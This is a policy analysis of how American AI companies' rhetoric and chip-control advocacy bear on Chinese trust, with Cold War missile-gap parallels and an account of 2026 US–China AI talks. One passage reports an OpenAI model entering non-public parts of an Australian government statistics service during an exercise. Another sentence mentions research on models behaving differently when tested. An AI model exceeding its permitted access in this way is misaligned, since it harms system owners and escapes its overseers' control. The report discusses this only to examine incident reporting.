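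### Engineers and safety researchers

Chinese engineers know American AI companies mainly through their products. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that visitors to laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai met technicians building their own models with Claude Code. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang Chi, who worked at the laboratory until 2026, described the tool as ubiquitous there. Anthropic's statements about China evidently did not stop these people from using it, but their use reveals little about what they think of American intentions. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that the Chinese authorities tolerated such use until the summer of 2026, when they told people to uninstall Anthropic's software, citing security flaws.

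Chinese safety researchers also follow American work closely. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode about a two-week visit that July, describes the opening of an AI safety centre at Tsinghua, where speakers cited METR and the British government's AI Security Institute as inspiration. Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 safety papers a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023, and some closely resembled Anthropic's research on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. One large Chinese technology company had an AI agent compile a daily report on the American safety debate. The account is useful but hard to check, because the host granted anonymity to everyone he met. Anthropic also sponsors the podcast.

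These are the people most likely to read a system card, and they seem to take American safety research seriously as science. That doesn't mean they treat it as evidence that the United States would keep an agreement. They were also not interested in everything Americans write about AI risk. When the podcast's host asked a professor who publishes on AI safety whether colleagues had read "AI 2027", the professor said no, because it was "too political". In this case, talk of a US–China race may have discouraged some of the best-qualified Chinese readers from reading a warning about AI.

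A few technical staff have objected to Anthropic publicly, including Yao Shunyu, who left the company partly over its statements, and DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu. More often, the complaints are about US government actions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Several people there argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it cut corners on testing. Anyone who wants chips has a motive to make this argument, but it is still the clearest sign that technical people in China discount American talk of safety because of the chip restrictions, which Anthropic asked for.

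Restrictions on people cause similar resentment. A professor interviewed for an article on Fudan University's website returned to China partly because Western governments were refusing visas to his Chinese doctoral students. He also said visits between American and Chinese scholars had become "tricky and sensitive".

### Officials and the experts who advise them

Much less is known about officials. Some certainly see the original texts, since the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of State Security have both responded to American companies or their models. Those officials can read the advocacy even when the tech press cuts it. Opinion polls are a poor guide to officials' views. Weiss compared five surveys and found that Chinese internet users and elites were more hawkish than the general public.

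The experts who advise officials are easier to reach. Race language could help opponents of safety rules win arguments inside China, even if it doesn't change what any Chinese official believes about the United States. Samm Sacks's account of the Shanghai participant who complained about the opening line of the White House's AI Action Plan points to this effect, which the claim under test leaves out. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Xiao makes a similar argument in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*.

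These people are well placed to know, but all of them want more cooperation or more safety work. None identifies a decision that American rhetoric changed, and none specifically blames a company's text.

In a broader set of conversations, described by Graylin and colleagues, Graylin found Chinese contacts willing to cooperate but doubtful that the United States would honour an agreement. That doubt matters most for reassurance. Their main grievance was export controls and blacklists, and their most common request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off the blacklists. None of the requests that Graylin ranked concerned corporate rhetoric. This is only weak evidence that the rhetoric was unimportant, because people hoping for concessions from the US government had little reason to bring up Amodei's essays.

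Officials have shown the same priorities. At the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

The two sides also mean different things by safety. Geopolitechs, whose author takes part in unofficial dialogues, describes the difference as strikingly large. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described safety as mainly about security and control over information. A system card would offer little reassurance to an official who defines safety that way, even if its publisher had never mentioned China.

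But Chinese experts do not all think this way. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries, including some from Chinese scientists worried about AI that deceives people, copies itself or improves itself out of control. Wasil and Durgin were looking for such statements, so their collection does not show how common the concern is. Some prominent figures were still calling for cooperation in early 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged joint work on catastrophic risks in February, the same month OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations about distillation.

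In an article summarised in ChinAI's *Around the Horn*, Li Ruixiang of Xiamen University argues that American AI companies have become quasi-sovereign bodies with influence over all areas of public policy. A Chinese official who agreed would take Anthropic's requests to Washington very seriously.

Nobody knows how many experts share that view. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a survey of AI experts in both countries as a simple first step towards agreement on the risks, which suggests that nobody had done one. Its suggested questions cover the risks and how to address them, so researchers would have to add questions about American companies.

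### An experiment on company rhetoric

An experiment could test the claim fairly directly. Researchers would assign Chinese volunteers at random to read one of the following in Chinese:

1. an unrelated article about technology;
2. a summary of an American company's system card;
3. the same company's request for chip controls on China;
4. both the summary and the request.

Everyone would then estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that the United States would honour an agreement to limit AI. If disclosures reassure people, the second group should give higher estimates than the first. If advocacy weakens that reassurance, the fourth group should give lower estimates than the second, and if advocacy cancels it, the fourth group's estimates should be no higher than the first group's. If the first two groups give the same estimates, the disclosures provided no reassurance for advocacy to weaken.

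The number of volunteers depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, and that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² ≈ 392

Four groups would need about 1,600 people, fewer than Gueorguiev or Yue recruited.

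Two additions would make the results more useful. To measure the effect of attribution, some volunteers could read Anthropic's allegation of "industrial-scale" distillation and others the White House's. To measure the effect of the cuts that Duff found, half of another group could read the Wall Street News translation of Amodei's essay and half the same translation with the missing paragraph restored. A Chinese survey company might refuse to distribute that paragraph, in which case the request for chip controls would be easier to use.

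Engineers may react differently from the general public, so the researchers should recruit them separately, perhaps from people who have written Chinese AI papers. Serving officials would almost certainly not take part. The nearest substitute would be Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues with Americans, but there are so few that an experiment could detect only a very large effect.

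## Defence-industry threat inflation and Soviet perceptions in the Cold War

Nobody has run that experiment, but the Cold War offers a rough substitute. American arms manufacturers could profit from fear of the Soviet Union, and some encouraged it. Soviet leaders knew this and sometimes raised it with American presidents. Their reactions help show whether a rival government treats companies' warnings as evidence of US intentions.

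### The bomber and missile gaps

Eisenhower came to regard the mid-1950s forecasts of a large Soviet long-range bomber force as a great error. In August 1958 he told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviets had carried out only "a small fraction" of what "certain people" had predicted two years earlier, and that the United States had made mistakes in its own programmes as a result. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records no complaint from him about aircraft makers.

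The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Fear of a missile gap followed, and American forecasts of the Soviet missile force varied enormously.

| Source and date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 by 1960 |
| National estimate, 1959 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961 |
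| CIA, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960, 100 by mid-1961 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
| Later research | Two at the end of 1960, or four by another count |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the separate CIA and Air Force forecasts and the count of two. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the count of four. A declassified Department of Defense history gives the 1959 figures and reports that an April 1960 review found only one operational Soviet launch site. The United States had an operational ICBM four months before the Soviet Union did, and it never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviets during the supposed gap.

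The Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates, and it stood to gain money and influence if people believed them. By 1961, American intelligence had identified actual launch sites and sharply cut its estimate of Soviet ICBMs. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, holding out for a number at least twice as high. He gave four reasons, and in one he inferred the size of the Soviet arsenal from Soviet hostility, arguing that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability" (the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961)).

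Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, and not every wrong estimate was an example of it. In 1957 there was very little evidence. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA by Bird and Bird, attributes the errors to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, Soviet deception and the real success of Soviet missile tests. It lists corporate goals among the pressures on the process, but not among the main causes. Until 1960, officials also forecast what the Soviets could build rather than what they probably would build. Some were comfortable with erring on the high side. In 1958 Defence Secretary Neil McElroy remarked that it "might be well" to overestimate Soviet capabilities, as long as officials remembered they were doing so, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of discussion at the 365th meeting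 of the NSC*.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev inflated the threat too. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

### Contractors, politicians and the press

The best-documented contractor in the affair is Thomas Lanphier, a vice-president of Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. He was also an Air Force reserve officer and a former assistant to Symington. In 1958 Symington took him to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to argue that the agency's figures were too low. Symington then wrote to Eisenhower that Dulles had "heavily underrated" Soviet missiles (Symington, in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*), although the agency was actually overrating them.

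Lanphier's company would have sold more missiles if the president had believed him. But Eisenhower understood that Lanphier's numbers came from working-level intelligence officers, so even here a contractor was promoting figures from inside the government. Eisenhower still suspected the industry. Time reported his private view that "overzealous missilemakers" were helping to create demand for larger programmes, and gave Lanphier as an example. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, he publicly warned about the "military-industrial complex", meaning the armed services and arms manufacturers, which shared an interest in military spending.

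Politicians did more than manufacturers to spread the idea of a missile gap. John F. Kennedy said in October 1960 that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles. Officials had briefed him that year, but their estimates were also too high, so the evidence does not show that he knew the gap was false. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later called the gap a "myth" that had done great harm, in a recording quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

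Magazines gave the alarm a wide audience. Phillips (1959), a retired brigadier general, asked in *The Reporter* article *The Growing Missile Gap* whether the Soviet Union would soon be able to attack without fearing retaliation. *Time*'s *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that American intelligence estimated the Russians had about 50 ICBMs ready to fire.

The alarm affected policy. Two months after Sputnik, Eisenhower thought that about two-thirds of a planned increase in defence funding was meant to steady public opinion rather than to meet a real need, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

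However, the United States did not always exaggerate Soviet forces. The American strategist Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, it underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, and that this lasted much longer than the gap's three years or so. Someone who dismissed every later warning about Soviet weapons because the missile gap had proved false in 1961 would have been wrong for most of the following decade.

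### Soviet doctrine about American capitalists

Soviet leaders already believed, independently of Lanphier, that arms makers influenced Washington. Lenin had taught that the search for profit drives capitalist states to war. If capitalist states were hostile by nature, as this implied, a manufacturer's warnings were not new evidence of American intentions.

In 1956 the Communist Party revised this doctrine. Khrushchev explained to the American diplomat Averell Harriman in June 1959 that the socialist countries were now strong enough to deter an imperialist war, so war was avoidable, though without a "100 percent guarantee" (the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). The revision made it worth finding out which Americans wanted an agreement. Khrushchev's son recalled in American Heritage's *Cold War Through Looking Glass* that his father had tried from his first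 months in power to learn whether the Americans were bent on war or open to a deal.

From 1967 Georgy Arbatov directed a Moscow institute that studied the United States for the Soviet leadership. Its analysts described American politics as a contest between realists who could accept détente and a military-industrial complex that opposed it. This theory was more flexible than Lenin's, because a president could belong to either side.

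### Khrushchev and Eisenhower at Camp David

In September 1959 Eisenhower and Khrushchev discussed how their military commanders pressed them for money. Khrushchev (1974) gives the fullest account in *Khrushchev Remembers*. In his telling, Eisenhower said that his commanders would ask for money for a programme and warn that the United States would otherwise fall behind the Soviet Union. "So I invariably give in," he said. Khrushchev replied that it was the same with him. He would tell his commanders there was no money, they would warn that the enemy would have superiority in a war, and he would end up recommending what they wanted.

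Eisenhower and Khrushchev were complaining about their armed services and did not mention manufacturers, so the conversation is evidence about military pressure and only indirectly about industry. Its wording is also uncertain because Khrushchev dictated his memoirs years later, in retirement. According to the foreword, they contain distortions and evasions and are more reliable on his state of mind than on facts. Eisenhower also did not always give in to the services. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* describes him lecturing the service chiefs for about half an hour on their duty to keep the budget down.

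Still, Khrushchev's state of mind is what matters here. He remembered the pressure on Eisenhower as a problem they shared, not as proof that the United States meant harm. He continued to think well of Eisenhower, and told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that Eisenhower "sincerely wanted disarmament", according to a transcript in the University of Maryland's digital archive. When an American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union in 1960, Khrushchev blamed the American government but singled out Allen Dulles.

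This sympathy did not produce an agreement. Eisenhower would accept a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons only with international controls, including reconnaissance flights over both countries. Khrushchev refused, and later explained that the Soviet Union could not submit to inspection while the United States had a large advantage in warheads, missiles and bases. By the time he dictated his memoirs, he thought controls had become possible because they would be "truly mutual". Inspectors would also have shown that his boasts about missiles were false, though he does not give this as a reason for refusing.

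Khrushchev said he turned down verification because the Soviet Union was behind. This counts against the lead-first argument that China will be more willing to make an agreement once it is clearly behind. China's leaders might calculate differently, particularly if inspectors could check a limit on AI without learning much about Chinese weaknesses.

### Gorbachev, Reagan and the Strategic Defense Initiative

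The later dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Manufacturers stood to earn a great deal from it, and Soviet leaders feared that a shield would let the United States strike first.

Mikhail Gorbachev raised the arms industry at his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva on 19 November 1985. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) records him as saying that people in both countries "earn their living from these matters" and that the same money would create more jobs in civilian industry. Reagan's diary summarises the remark more harshly, with Gorbachev saying that American "munitions makers" kept people "upset at the Soviets so they can sell more weapons". The official note-takers may have softened what Gorbachev said, or Reagan may have exaggerated it.

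Reagan answered Gorbachev that his government spent more on social programmes than on defence and that two-thirds of the military budget went on personnel. He said American industry mainly wanted to sell consumer products and had no economic interest in a continued build-up. That was true of most companies, but Gorbachev was talking about weapons manufacturers.

Gorbachev also objected to what private American organisations wrote. He complained that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted to use the arms race to weaken the Soviet Union, and pointed out that it had advised Reagan's administration. He cited think-tank studies as evidence of "delusions" in the American ruling class, such as the belief that the United States could rush ahead in technology and gain military superiority.

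This is the closest Cold War parallel to Chinese state media attacking Anthropic's *2028* paper. Gorbachev had learned what a private American think tank was recommending, connected it to the US government and complained to Reagan about it, which shows that such texts can reach a rival state's leader. But in the same speech he said that the Soviet Union was willing to improve relations without preconditions and urged Reagan to give new momentum to the arms talks, so his grievance over the think tank's advice did not stop him from negotiating.

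Gorbachev's explanation of SDI changed over time. In a private meeting that afternoon he conceded that strategic defence had "captivated the President's imagination". The National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005) interprets the records as showing that he came to see SDI as a product of Reagan's own horror of nuclear war, and probably not of the industry's needs. The two leaders met again in Reykjavik the following October and failed to agree because Reagan would not give up SDI research in space. Nonproarchive's *Pages 244-245 from FCO 82-1724* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office document that appears to concern this meeting, reports that Gorbachev concluded that the wishes of the military-industrial complex governed American policy.

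If both accounts are right, Gorbachev credited Reagan's convictions when the talks went fairly well and blamed the arms industry when they broke down. The industry's behaviour had hardly changed in the meantime, so in that case it did not determine what he believed about the United States. Blaming the industry may also have been convenient, because it let him criticise American policy without calling Reagan a liar.

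### Whether the belief changed Soviet decisions

Soviet leaders' views of the US defence industry's influence changed over time. In 1959 Khrushchev saw military lobbying as a domestic pressure that a president might resist. After the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev apparently thought the industry controlled policy, which would be a reason to discount anything a president promised. Yet in December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

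No well-documented Soviet decision can be traced to a belief about American arms makers. The likeliest candidates have other explanations:

- Moscow deployed very few of its first ICBMs. American intelligence attributed this to the missile, which was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and thought the Soviets had made the decision in about 1958.
- Khrushchev rejected inspections in 1959 because his country was behind.
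- In January 1986, two months after hearing Reagan's defence of the industry, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, the opposition he had to overcome was from his own military.

The industry could also have affected Soviet decisions less directly. Alarm in the United States led Eisenhower to spend more on weapons. Khrushchev's commanders then cited American weapons when they asked for money, and he gave it to them. Each step has some support, although no source links a particular contractor's campaign to a particular Soviet programme. On this account, advocacy matters because it changes what the American government does, and the rival responds to those changes whether or not its leaders have heard of the company.

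The missile gap also shows that a rival may welcome exaggeration. Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had. According to a State Department record of another conference with Eisenhower, the American diplomat Charles Bohlen thought they were well aware that the military balance was against them. An American senator or contractor who overstated Soviet strength helped Khrushchev bluff. But the bluff also risked provoking an American buildup. At the same conference, Eisenhower was considering up to 100 additional ICBMs in response to Soviet "truculence and arrogance".

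### How AI developers differ from defence contractors

The most important difference from the AI case is that defence contractors such as Convair published nothing like a system card. They had not reassured Moscow, so their lobbying could not weaken any reassurance of their own. The reassurances that Soviet leaders did hear came from presidents, such as Reagan's offer to share SDI with everyone. The Cold War can therefore show how a rival interprets companies' influence, but not what happens when the same company both reassures a rival and lobbies against it.

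Defence contractors also had a simpler commercial motive. They sold weapons to the American government, and a larger Soviet threat meant larger orders. Anthropic and OpenAI sell mostly to ordinary customers around the world, and restrictions on China could weaken their competition. A Chinese official therefore has to guess more about motive than a Soviet one did. The requests also differ, since Lanphier wanted the United States to build more missiles, whereas Anthropic wants it to deny China chips. Denying chips would affect China directly, whatever Beijing thought of Anthropic's reasons.

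Cold War defence contractors spoke mainly to generals, members of Congress and the American public. AI executives publish essays that anyone can read, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry has answered one of them. Beijing can therefore see a company's hostility more easily, but the company can also reassure Beijing in ways Convair never could, by addressing Chinese readers, answering their objections or warning them about flaws in their software.

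AI developers also know more than contractors did. Lanphier relied on information from government officers, while American officials rely partly on Anthropic for evidence of Chinese distillation. That gives the company more influence over what its government believes and makes its claims harder for outsiders to check. Photographs of launch sites from spy planes and satellites settled the missile-gap debate within about four years. Government evaluators can test a Chinese model after its release, as they did with Kimi K3, but they have no comparably direct way to see how much the model learned from Claude.

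A Cold War contractor such as Convair handed its missiles over to the Air Force, so Moscow had no reason to fear the company itself. Anthropic, by contrast, runs Claude Mythos itself and chooses who may use it. Chinese officials who worry about that model therefore have reason to care about the company's intentions as well as Washington's.

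## What happened in US–China talks on AI in 2026

For much of 2026, American companies accused Chinese competitors of theft and pressed for tighter chip controls. Over the same months, Trump and Xi met three times and set up two ways for their governments to discuss AI. If the companies' hostility made Beijing less willing to deal with Washington, the effect should have appeared in these talks. But neither arrangement required much of either government, so they are weak evidence of how far the two trust each other.

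### From Beijing to Washington

At their Beijing summit in May, the presidents agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place about four months later. In July, China's Commerce Ministry asked for more dialogue while threatening to retaliate over distillation. When asked in early September about an upcoming dialogue, China said the two sides were in communication about AI (Li (2026), *中美将举行人工智能对话？*).

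The first session took place in New York around 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days.

| 2026 | Talks between the governments | American companies | US government measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April | US official says AI will be on the presidents' agenda (24 April) | OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of distillation (February); Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | White House memo on distillation (23 April) |
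| May | Presidents agree in Beijing to open AI talks | Anthropic's *2028* calls for a larger lead (14 May) | |
| June–July | Liu Bin speaks at the World AI Conference (18 July) | Anthropic accuses Alibaba (10 June) and calls for tighter chip controls (July) | Order bars all foreigners from two Anthropic models (12–30 June); White House accuses Moonshot (22 July) |
| Early and mid-September | China confirms contact about AI | Amodei's essay (12 September) | Security agencies accuse six Chinese developers (8 September) |
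| Late September | First AI dialogue; Washington summit (24–25 September) | Altman and Amodei brief the UN Security Council (23 September) | |
| November | Presidents meet in Shenzhen (19 November) | Anthropic's restated ownership rule takes effect (12 November); Amodei's second essay | New chip rule (16 November) |

Companies and the US government were often pressing China at the same time, so the timeline does not show which of them had what effect. The closest thing to a test came in September. China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's essay on 14 September, and eleven days later the summit ended with an agreement on a channel for AI incidents. But China had confirmed contact about AI before the essay came out, so the agreement was probably already in preparation, and the timing shows only that the essay did not stop it.

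### What the two governments announced

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching texts published by the White House and China's State Council. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the State Council used "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the State Council "in November".

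The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Two days after the announcement, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

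The incident channel was the most concrete result of the talks, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. For the channel to work, a developer would have to notice an incident and tell its own government, which would have to judge it serious enough to warn the other. The government receiving the warning would then have to decide whether it faced an accident or an attack.

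In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The threshold matters because officials might disagree about whether such an incident is too minor to report to a rival or is the kind of warning the channel was for.

The companies' reputations in Beijing could matter more when the governments use the channel than when they created it. If an Anthropic model accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington's alert would depend largely on Anthropic's account of what happened. A Chinese official who considered the company an enemy might not believe that account.

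### Progress or a thin result

Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Some analysts thought the AI dialogue would matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

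According to Chow, former US officials gave a more self-interested reason for talking, which was that Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government can benefit from talking even to a rival it expects to cheat, so the talks are weak evidence that either side felt reassured.

Others thought the talks achieved little. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the channel with US–Soviet crisis contacts during the Cold War. He argued that the United States and China still had no shared criteria for when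 to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

In September the two governments promised to talk and to warn each other, but the critics were right that neither accepted a limit on what it could build. The governments did commit to a second meeting, which the 2024 talks in Geneva had not led to.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

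On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments still had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

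Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

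None of these accounts describes a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) still described the session as due that month. The governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange they had promised, and the results that officials reported came from the presidents.

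If Bessent's account is right, the promise about military decisions addresses how the US government would use AI against a rival, which system cards leave out. But neither government explained how the other could check that it was keeping the promise.

### Little effect, or a smaller agreement

Companies' rhetoric may have little effect on diplomacy, because governments bargain over their own interests. Alternatively, it may have led to a narrower agreement than the two governments would otherwise have reached.

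Officials did not mention companies when they explained the modest result. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November (Yuyuantantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Yuyuantantian's demands also changed. After the summit, it suggested at least three topics for November:

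1. Common standards for classifying AI risks, including a definition of "major risk".
2. Rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a government fails to report.
3. A wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

The first topic resembles one of the conditions the outlet had set in August, but the list does not include its other condition, that Washington investigate American companies. The outlet was also more optimistic about cooperation than it had been a few months earlier. This suggests that its complaints about Anthropic were not a firm condition for talks, although the list was not exhaustive and Chinese negotiators may have raised the complaints in private.

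Beijing kept negotiating even when the US government itself applied pressure. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips. The same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the meeting. She objected to "closed and exclusive" groups but said the two sides were in contact about the meeting (Zeng (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Neither measure stopped the presidents from meeting, so a chief executive's essay was unlikely to stop them.

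The best evidence that advocacy narrowed the agreement comes from the American side. Trump resisted guardrails for a reason close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had been telling the government about the need to stay ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the companies helped persuade either man, their advocacy could have led the US to offer less without changing what anyone in Beijing believed.

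But the administration had made dominance its goal before the companies submitted their Action Plan proposals. In September 2026 the companies were also asking for more caution than Trump wanted. Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments and infrastructure operators worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities. According to ABC News, remarks like these helped create the conditions for the summit. The companies may therefore have made the agreement slightly more extensive.

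Bessent and He, who led the first dialogue, were also their countries' trade negotiators. Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the state dinner on 24 September, which gave them a chance to lobby, but none of these accounts describes a company taking part in the negotiations.

The evidence suggests that companies' rhetoric did little to reduce Beijing's willingness to negotiate. It is too thin to show whether the companies' arguments for an American lead kept the American offer small. An American draft from early in the year that offered more than the final text would be some evidence that they did, especially if officials had cited those arguments when they cut it.

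### Proposals for reducing the conflict

Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If Chinese and American developers published comparable safety tests, Beijing could compare American disclosures with those of its own companies. American companies would also lose one of their arguments against Chinese rivals, that few publish such tests.

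Bessent expected the two sides to discuss pre-release testing, but China's public summary of the dialogue did not list it. Trump would also resist binding duties, having said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). More disclosure might not reassure anyone. Anthropic's account of Mythos alarmed some Chinese readers because they believed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could hinder cooperation.

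Engineers at the company that runs a model will usually learn of an incident before any government does, so a direct line between American and Chinese developers could save time. Regular contact might also help each side judge whether the other's warnings were sincere.

But American officials were already worried about distillation and the Chinese request for access to Mythos, so they would probably suspect Chinese developers of using the contact to obtain technology. Companies could reduce this risk by exchanging only incident reports and warnings about software flaws, but even a warning can help an attacker until someone fixes the flaw.

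California could offer another way to build trust. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuantantian that the state could act first while Washington moved slowly. California can set rules for developers based there, but it cannot lift export controls or make promises about how the US military will use AI.

China's Commerce Ministry said it would handle the follow-up to the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, which ties safety to trade disputes that could break out at any time. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test relations after Shenzhen. The tariff truce runs out in January 2027. A separate channel for AI incidents could keep working if the trade talks collapsed.

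Beijing has reasons to object to separate safety talks. They would deny China a chance to offer restraint in exchange for chips, and the trade talks already involve officials senior enough to make such a bargain. One compromise would protect the incident channel from trade disputes but leave larger agreements, which may require concessions on chips, to the trade negotiators.

Without waiting for either government to act, companies could stop citing their safety disclosures when they ask for restrictions on China. Chinese readers would then have less reason to expect a system card to be used to argue for more restrictions. However, Congress needs evidence about dangerous capabilities, and system cards contain some of the best available. A company could still give Congress the test results and argue for chip controls separately, but a suspicious reader in Beijing would easily connect the two.
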